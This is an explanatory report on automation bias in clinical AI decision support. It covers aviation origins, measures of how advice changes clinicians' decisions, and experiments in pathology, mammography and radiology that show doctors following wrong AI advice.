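# Automation bias, information overload and unintended effects of AI decision support in clinical care

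## Background: AI decision support and automation bias

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician marks, scores, alerts or advice about a particular patient, while the clinician still makes the decision. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as warnings that two drugs interact. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

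A commission error means acting on wrong advice from a system. For example, a program draws a box round a small shadow near the top of the right lung on a chest X-ray. The shadow is only the spot where a rib crosses a blood vessel, and the radiologist would have dismissed it without the box. Instead, she reports a possible tumour, and the patient goes for a CT scan he did not need. An omission error means missing something because the system did not flag it. Suppose the same X-ray also shows a real tumour, half hidden behind the heart, which the program has not marked. The radiologist deals with the boxed shadow and moves on to the next patient without noticing the tumour.

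Radiologists overlooked tumours behind the heart long before they had any software, so a missed tumour counts as automation bias only if the radiologist would have found it without the program. Establishing that takes an experiment in which people judge the same cases with and without the aid, because nobody can tell from a single patient.

### What the software shows, and when

The output can be a box on an image or a risk score, which is a number for how likely, for example, a ward patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It can also be an interruptive alert, a window that halts the clinician's work until she responds, for example when she prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. The most recent form is written advice from a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on text and answers questions in fluent prose. An LLM can propose a diagnosis,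 summarise a record or draft a reply to a patient.

The timing of the software's output matters as much as its form. Some imaging software performs triage before anyone reads the scans, moving a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. The US regulator treats triage software as a separate product class, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* counted nine triage-and-notification products among the additions in one update. Triage can cause harm even when the radiologist reads every scan correctly, because a scan that the software wrongly leaves in the ordinary queue may wait for hours. Other programs show their marks during the reading, which steers the radiologist's search from the start. A third kind withholds its marks until the radiologist has formed a view, and she then looks again. This takes longer, but it lets her compare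 her independent judgement with the software's.

Risk scores are usually calculated in the background and may reach a clinician before she has examined the patient. Alerts interrupt other tasks. The clinician may ask for written advice before she has thought about the case, while she is thinking about it, or afterwards as a check.

Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, divides decision support tools by how they affect the user's work. Some augment a human ability, as a microscope does; his example is a monitor that plots vital signs as lines so that a nurse can see a pattern. Others take over part of the task and leave the human to evaluate the result. Most of the AI discussed in this report is of the second kind, though the line is blurry in practice and depends on the user. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that a vendor may sell a product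 as decision support while clinicians under pressure to be productive adopt its recommendations with little or no assessment, which amounts to decision substitution. Their example is a discharge-planning algorithm that classifies a patient as fit to go home with physiotherapy, although he cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more inside. The recommendation may be reasonable given the medical record, but someone who knows about the stairs has to assess it.

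Computerised decision support can still improve care. Janhonen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which it improved both the targeted processes of care and patient outcomes.

### How often the output is right

Three measures describe how accurately software flags patients with a disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is.

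In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 10 show a tumour, and the software reading them has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags 9 of the 10 films with tumours and 99 of the 990 without. Only 9 of its 108 flags are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Of the 892 unflagged films, one shows a tumour. A radiologist who works with this software for a few months will learn that most flags are false and that unflagged films almost never show a tumour. Developers can change the threshold at which the software flags a film. A lower threshold catches more tumours but produces more false flags.

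### How widespread the tools are

The closest thing to an official count is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list of AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised for marketing. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that follows the list. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 the year before. MedTech Dive downloaded the list in May 2026 and found that most of the products were for radiology.

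The figure of 1,614 is a count of products authorised for sale, not of hospitals that use them, and the FDA warns that the list is incomplete. The list also excludes much decision support by design, because software that advises a professional can fall outside the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, one condition for this is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Busy professionals may not do so in practice. The Medical Futurist also reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that runs on an LLM. If that is right, all the written advice that clinicians get from LLMs comes through routes that the list does not cover.

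### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996, in aviation research. By then, flight computers handled navigation, fuel-efficient routing and fault detection as well as flying the plane. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly by computer displays, in scenarios that allowed both omission and commission errors. They attributed the errors to using automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

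Because pilots also miss things without computers, Skitka's team included a comparison group in an experiment described in *Automation*, a final report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They held a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The team had told these participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

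Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was visible on the same screen, and 23% of them followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, but lost roughly half of that gain on the 12 where it failed.

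Because the study had a comparison group, it is good evidence that an aid can cause people to miss what they would otherwise have noticed. The size of the effect may not carry over to radiology, however. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, and they could have caught every failure of the aid by checking an instrument that was always right. A radiologist has no such instrument and must interpret an ambiguous film, so following a program that is usually right may be reasonable even though it is sometimes wrong.

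Medical researchers took up the subject later and studied it less. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) trace the medical work through a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which drew on studies from 1999 to 2006, mostly of yes-or-no decisions on tasks without images. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting negative consultations, cases in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing advice. The next section discusses that measure and its alternatives. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate, from fields such as reading electrocardiograms, that wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. The estimate comes from a small body of research that mostly predates present-day AI.

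### Complacency, anchoring and trust

Writers on the subject often run automation bias together with three neighbouring ideas.

Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable system less than the risk requires. Checking a reliable system less often than an unreliable one is reasonable in itself. Complacency concerns how a person supervises a system over weeks, whereas automation bias concerns how she reaches a particular judgement. The two overlap in omission errors, but a clinician who checks an output carefully, finds evidence against it and follows it anyway shows automation bias without complacency.

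Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or answer to influence later judgement, even if it is irrelevant or doesn't come from a machine. A pathologist who sees an AI estimate that 60% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells may settle on 50% where she would otherwise have said 40%. If she had written down 40% first, her own figure would have been the anchor and could have kept her from following good advice. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a system's output as one aspect of automation bias, which seems fair as long as the clinician sees the output before making her own estimate.

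Skitka's experiment suggests that overtrust, or believing a machine is more reliable than it is, does not fully explain why people follow its wrong advice. Her participants underestimated the aid. They thought it was about 81% reliable for announcing events and 82% for giving correct instructions, when the true figure was 94% for both, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an "overtrust account" alongside one based on mental shortcuts. A clinician who says she is sceptical of AI may therefore be no less likely than her colleagues to follow its wrong advice.

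### Bias and complacency as problems of attention

Skitka suggested two reasons why the students might have followed the aid if they did not overrate it. They may never have looked at the gauges, because they stopped searching once the aid gave an instruction. Or they may have looked, seen the conflict and given the gauges too little weight. A third possibility is that a person looks straight at the contrary evidence and does not take it in. A second view of the lung will help the radiologist if she had not looked behind the heart, but may do nothing if she looked there and did not notice the tumour.

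The best-known theory in the field also centres on attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which earlier writers had mostly kept apart, and argued that they are overlapping results of how people distribute attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one, and she moves her attention to the work that seems to need it. In their model, a long run without visible failures then encourages her to withdraw a little more attention from the automation, while a failure with obvious consequences pushes her back towards checking it.

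The second half of that loop is weak in medicine. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, a radiologist who only glanced at the unflagged films would be right 891 times out of 892. She might learn of the one missed tumour a year later, or never, so her experience would keep confirming that a glance is enough. On this account, automation bias is not a sign of laziness or ignorance, and expertise does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey found both phenomena in experts as well as novices.

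### The job that automation leaves behind

Hospitals nonetheless count on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as a "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises what the AI produces. It doubts that people review consistently enough to fill that role.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this doubt about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest. Much of the rest was monitoring, which Bainbridge thought close to impossible because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to enforce attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.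 When something does go wrong, operators have to take over with skills they have had little chance to practise.

Bainbridge's deeper objection is that, logically, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is not obviously good enough to overrule the system.

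Not all of this applies to hospitals. A radiologist with a full list is not watching an idle display, so the half-hour limit has little bearing on her work. She can also study an X-ray for as long as she wants, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds. The logical objection is weaker too, since a program and a doctor tend to fail on different patients, and a doctor who is worse on average can still catch some of the program's errors. But she catches them only if she examines the film properly herself, and then the program has saved her little work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

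## Measuring how advice changes a decision

A doctor who works with a program catches some of its errors and adopts others, while the program corrects some of hers. Researchers often report only her overall accuracy with and without the program. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly alone and 85 with the program's help. She may have corrected five mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 15 and changed ten right answers to wrong ones. Her accuracy is 85% either way, but in the second case ten patients are worse off than if she had worked alone.

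Asking clinicians how much they trust the software does not show which of the two happened. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that trust scores do not show whether people follow an AI in the right cases. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but followed it anyway. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not much better, because they may have reached the same answer on their own.

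### Spoiled and rescued answers

A consultation is negative if advice leads someone to change a correct judgement to a wrong one, and positive if it leads them to change a wrong judgement to a correct one. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, calls negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias. The alternative is to count every wrong decision that follows wrong advice, but that includes decisions by people who had the same wrong answer before they saw the advice.

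Researchers usually report negative consultations as a share of all cases, which is hard to interpret. A clinician can only change a right answer to a wrong one if she was initially right and the AI was wrong, which may happen in a small minority of cases. A rate of 3% could come from a clinician who often receives bad advice but nearly always resists it, or from one who rarely receives bad advice but always follows it.

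Schemmer and colleagues (2023) measured this with two ratios. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formal definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures adoption of correct advice. It is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the right answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures resistance to wrong advice. It is the share of cases in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was first right and the AI was wrong. The ideal is 100% for both. Neither ratio means much alone, since a clinician who copies every output has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who ignores the software has the reverse.

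### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a clinician makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and gets 80% right. An AI gets 90% right, and its errors are independent of hers, so it is no more likely to fail on the cases she gets wrong. Her RAIR and RSR are both 60%, and she changes an answer only when the AI disagrees with her.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Answers she changes | Right at the end |
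|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 32 spoiled | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 108 rescued | 108 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 140 | 876 |

With the aid, she is right in 87.6% of cases, up from 80%. The AI alone would have been right in 90%, so she would have done better by copying its every answer, the extreme case of automation bias, than by thinking about each case. With a RAIR of 60%, she would have to resist 90% of the AI's wrong advice to match its accuracy.

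*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports measured ratios of about this size, with a RAIR and an RSR of about 64% each, although the RSR is based on only 48 decisions.

The number of over-reliance cases in the same table depends on how over-reliance is defined. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several definitions. Under what it calls the traditional view, any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice is over-reliance. That would give 52 cases here, including 20 in which the clinician was already wrong before she saw the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view and ten used the one behind RAIR and RSR, so two papers that both report "over-reliance" may have counted different things.

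### When the aid starts to do harm

The aid does net harm when the clinician spoils more answers than she rescues. If *h* is her accuracy alone and *a* is the AI's accuracy, and their errors are independent, the two shares are:

- rescued = (1 − *h*) × *a* × RAIR
- spoiled = *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − RSR)

In the example, the rescued share is 0.2 × *a* × 0.6, or 0.12*a*. The spoiled share is 0.8 × (1 − *a*) × 0.4, or 0.32 − 0.32*a*. They are equal when 0.44*a* = 0.32, which gives *a* = 0.727. Below an accuracy of about 73%, the aid spoils more answers than it rescues. At 70%, for instance, it rescues 84 of every 1,000 answers and spoils 96.

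The threshold is lower than her own accuracy of 80%, so a program somewhat less accurate than she is can still help her, because she is more likely to follow it when it is right. The threshold also rises steeply with skill. For a specialist who is right in 95% of cases and has the same habits, it is about 93%, so a program with 90% accuracy would improve the first clinician's decisions but worsen the specialist's. A hospital that knew these numbers could estimate how much accuracy a model can lose after deployment (discussed in a later section) before staff would be better off without it.

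In practice, the clinician's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as faint tumours, are hard for both. Suppose that the AI is still right in 90% of cases, but that both it and the clinician get 60 cases wrong instead of 20. The AI then has fewer chances to help or mislead her, because it is right on only 140 of her 200 mistakes and wrong on only 40 of her 800 correct answers. With its advice, she corrects 84 mistakes, changes 16 correct answers to wrong ones and finishes at 86.8% accuracy.

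The break-even point also depends on how much their errors overlap. If the AI failed on every case she gets wrong, it could not correct any of her mistakes, and any further errors could only do harm, so the break-even point would be 80%, her own accuracy. If the two never failed on the same case, it would be 70%.

RAIR and RSR exclude cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same error. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defends restricting the measures to disagreements on the grounds that agreement is not clear evidence of reliance. That is reasonable for measuring reliance, but a clinician who is wrong may stop looking or decide not to ask a colleague when the AI agrees with her, and neither ratio measures this effect.

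### Judging a choice by its outcome

Researchers who use RAIR and RSR grade each choice by how it turned out, which can be unfair to the person who made it. In the example, the clinician and the AI disagree on 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 (69%) of them. If she could not tell its good advice from its bad, her best policy would be to switch to its answer every time. She would get 900 cases right, 24 more than she does now, but her RSR would be zero.

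*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related objection, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes defining reliance as the probability of following the AI, measuring separately how well a person tells good advice from bad, and comparing their results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. Separating reliance from judgement matters in practice because a clinician who follows too little advice, good or bad, may need to learn how accurate the software is, whereas one who follows the wrong advice needs a way to recognise it.

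*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a non-clinical experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

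### Weight of advice

Many clinical judgements are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. For these, researchers measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The pathologist in the earlier anchoring example moved from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60%. That is 10 of the 20 percentage points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

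The formula can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice, and it is undefined when the two are identical. If she starts at 40%, the AI's estimate is 41% and she ends at 45%, the weight is 5. The result can also be negative, when she moves away from the advice. Some researchers reset such values to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. They use a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left between her and the AI. This variant ignores the direction of movement. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees 60% and drops to 30% has a weight of advice of −0.5 on the original formula but 0.25 on the variant, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI.

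No version of the measure shows whether someone was right to move toward the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, and that people typically give advice only about 0.3. In another study they cite, general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an algorithm gave its advice an average weight of 0.54. The best weight depends on whose estimate is more accurate, so 0.54 would be too low for an excellent algorithm and too high for a poor one.

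### An experiment with 28 pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues applied both kinds of measure in one experiment. They recruited 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

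Pathologists routinely estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, and they often disagree. Genetic tests on a tumour need enough tumour DNA in the sample. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample that contains too little and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

The researchers used a working AI model rather than answers they had made up. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because its developers had trained it on only one of the study's three image collections.

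On average, the AI helped. Without time pressure, the experts' estimates were off by 13.55 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.74 with the AI. Under the countdown, the errors were 15.29 and 12.23 points.

The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved across this threshold to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these, and the expert corrected a mistake. In the other 38, the AI was wrong and the expert abandoned a correct judgement. These 38 negative consultations made up about 7% of all aided estimates.

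The experts' estimates became more accurate on average, but the changes that moved a sample across the threshold for sequencing did slightly more harm than good. The gap between 38 and 29 could be due to chance, but average error can fall without a matching improvement in the decisions that depend on the estimates.

Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates each, but they were more severe under time pressure. In these cases the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 19.42 points without the countdown and 27.79 with it. The evidence for this difference is weak, because each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, with standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points, and the team reported it descriptively, without a significance test. The evidence is stronger that time pressure shifted experts towards the AI's advice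 in general. On the 0-to-1 variant, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown on each image is unlike the pressure of a long day's caseload.

The weight participants gave the AI fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of years in practice. This would protect more experienced participants from bad advice, but they would also benefit less from good advice. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more weight, although the study cannot show whether the confidence came first.

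The experts also appeared to be selective about when they followed the AI. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would appear even if the experts had exercised no judgement. A first estimate that is far from the truth is often partly a slip, so a second look tends to bring the expert closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI figure.

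The negative consultations raise the same problem, because everyone worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second, and nobody made two unaided estimates. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week might well estimate 27% two weeks later without any software. If the AI's incorrect estimate had also been 27%, that change would count as a negative consultation. A comparison group that worked unaided both times would have shown how many of the 38 negative consultations the AI caused.

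### Older estimates and the value of a control group

Goddard's thesis shows how much a control group can change the results. She screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, of which 30 concerned health care. Only four were similar enough to pool. In three, clinicians interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and in the fourth, nurses looked for errors in orders for children's drug infusions. All four compared people who saw faulty computer output with people who judged the same material without it.

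Participants who saw the faulty output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who did not see it. The pooled risk of a wrong decision was 1.26 times as high with the faulty output (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This matches the 26% increase in the previous section, which Rosbach and colleagues credit to a later review. Roughly three quarters of the errors made with the faulty output would probably have happened anyway, but without the control groups, a reader might have blamed the software for all of them.

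Goddard also found four studies that reported negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases, but she left them out of the pooled estimate because they had no such control. In one of them, 6% of consultations were negative and 12% positive, a net gain. Rosbach and colleagues note that their own rate of 7% falls within this range, and take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across medical fields. The match is weak evidence, because the rate depends on how often clinicians were initially right and how often the system was wrong. In one of the older studies, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before searching online and 50% afterwards. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, losing about a quarter of their initial correct answers. The same 7% would be a much smaller share of the correct answers for clinicians who initially got 80% right.

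The evidence was still thin five years later, when Lyell and Coiera (2017) described a fragmented literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. Few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The review did find automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Human factors researchers had mostly thought that it arises when people do several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did.

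### Asking for an unaided answer first

Relative AI reliance (RAIR), relative self-reliance (RSR), negative consultations and weight of advice all require people to answer first without the AI. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used a step-by-step design in which people decide, see the advice and decide again. Only four showed the advice from the start, and some used both designs.

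Asking for a first answer changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A radiologist who has searched the whole film and committed to an answer is anchored to it, and the software's marks can no longer cause her to stop searching early. The results may therefore apply to products that withhold their marks until the radiologist has formed a view, but understate the effect of products that show them immediately. Asking twice also prompts people to reconsider, so some may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. A two-week gap between answers, as in the pathology experiment, weakens the memory of the first answer but allows more random variation.

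An experiment that shows participants the advice immediately needs a separate group without AI, or a second session in which the same people read the cases unaided. It can then measure the overall effect on accuracy and errors, including omission errors, under conditions closer to normal work, but it cannot show which individual answers the advice changed.

The measured effect of advice also depends on who takes part. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who get more answers wrong than specialists do, so advice has more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to change to wrong ones.

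### Experiments with too many errors

Real AI systems may be wrong too rarely to make the effects of wrong advice easy to study. If a clinician is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 95%, a set of 100 cases will include only about four in which the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, far too few to estimate her RSR. Researchers therefore often give the AI a much higher error rate than a real product would have.

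This can reverse the conclusion about whether the aid helps. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the invented clinician with a RAIR and RSR of 60% falls from 80% accuracy to 78.8%. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, she reaches 89.8% with the same RAIR and RSR. In one mammography experiment, a simulated system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the experiment's figures to practice.

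RAIR and RSR should generalize to other AI systems better than overall accuracy does, since researchers can measure them with an error-prone AI and then recalculate the result for a more accurate one. But this assumes that people treat both systems alike, and they probably don't. Goddard cites studies in which complacency increased when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model would predict. Clinicians may therefore resist wrong advice more often in an experiment with an error-prone AI than they would at work.

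## Wrong advice from image readers and risk scores

A 2023 mammography experiment is still a common reference point for automation bias in radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI, but the AI system was fake. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

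When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8% and very experienced ones in 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean unnecessary follow-up for healthy women.

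The fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice. The study reports no readings made without a suggestion, so the gap combines that harm with the benefit of right advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 films correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points instead of 60. Even with the correct answer on the screen, they chose a different one in about a fifth of cases.

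*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. AI can mislead readers by missing a cancer as well as by assigning the wrong category. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer.

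### Following advice while rating it poorly

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

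The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Regardless of the label, they were about 40 percentage points more accurate with good advice than with bad advice. For the other doctors, the difference was about 38 points. Here too, nobody diagnosed the cases without advice.

Gaube and colleagues called doctors "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice. By this definition, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors were susceptible, while 28% and 17%, respectively, got both cases right. Two cases per person are too few to tell whether some radiologists are easily led and others are immune. The radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If each of them had a 50% chance on each case, a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter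 both right, close to the actual result. None of the personal characteristics the team measured predicted who would be misled.

### A biased model and its explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did include an unaided comparison in a randomised study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study, in which 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

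The participants' accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias, meaning that it erred in a consistent way rather than at random. About half of the participants also saw image explanations, which are meant to show which parts of the X-ray led to the prediction.

Without explanations, the standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, a hospital's overall accuracy would fall if more than about one in five patients received biased predictions.

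With explanations, the gain from the standard model was 4.4 points and the loss from the biased one was 9.1. The explanations recovered 2.3 of the lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done nothing or undone more than half of the damage. Jabbour thinks the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. If a model predicts pneumonia and highlights the edge of the heart, for example, the clinician will be suspicious only if she knows that this is an odd place to look for pneumonia.

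Other studies of image explanations have produced mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations that resembled a dermatologist's. That difference was significant, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. Both studies averaged results over right and wrong advice, so they do not show whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice.

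### How radiographers changed their minds

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a working AI model with real errors. The model had performed well on its test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand from an Australian hospital. It reported 99.3% confidence in one of its nine wrong answers.

The participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them. Each judged whether three examinations showed anything abnormal, first unaided, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the model, and finally with the model's result and its percentage confidence.

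The heatmaps made almost no difference overall. After participants saw the model's answer, their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.6%, slightly above the model's own 57.1%. It rose by 13.4 points on the examinations where the model was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong, but only the rise was statistically significant. A model this weak could help because participants tended to make mistakes on different examinations from the model. Working alone, they scored 62.3% on the examinations the model got wrong and 49.2% on those it got right.

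On examinations that did show an abnormality, however, the heatmap lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%. Accuracy then rose to 72.4% after the verdict.

Students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds in 32.7% of their responses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. When the model was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. Viewing conditions were poor, as only 3% of participants used a diagnostic workstation and 43% used a mobile phone, which gave them little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's verdict.

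### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, much as a risk score sorts patients into groups. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether advice was right.

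The labels had no bearing on recovery rates. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
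|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians who followed the labels got results that appeared to confirm them. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At those rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to keep count across 60 cases and compare recovery among treated patients only.

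Even a physician who kept count would have had weak evidence against the labels. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points in their recovery rates. Someone who assumed the AI had been properly tested could reasonably keep believing it.

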